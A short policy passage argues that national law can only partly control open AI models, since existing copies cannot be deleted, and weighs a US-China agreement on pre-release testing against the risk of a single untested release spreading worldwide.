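Domestic law can only partly control open models. A government can forbid companies to use a foreign open model, and the European Commission can order its developer to stop offering it in the EU, but neither can delete the copies that people already have. Controlling open models would therefore require agreement from the countries where their developers work. Because only a few companies can afford to train the strongest ones, and many of those companies are Chinese, an agreement between the US and China to test models before publication could address most of the problem. But every later model would need the same test, and a single untested release could spread worldwide within hours.
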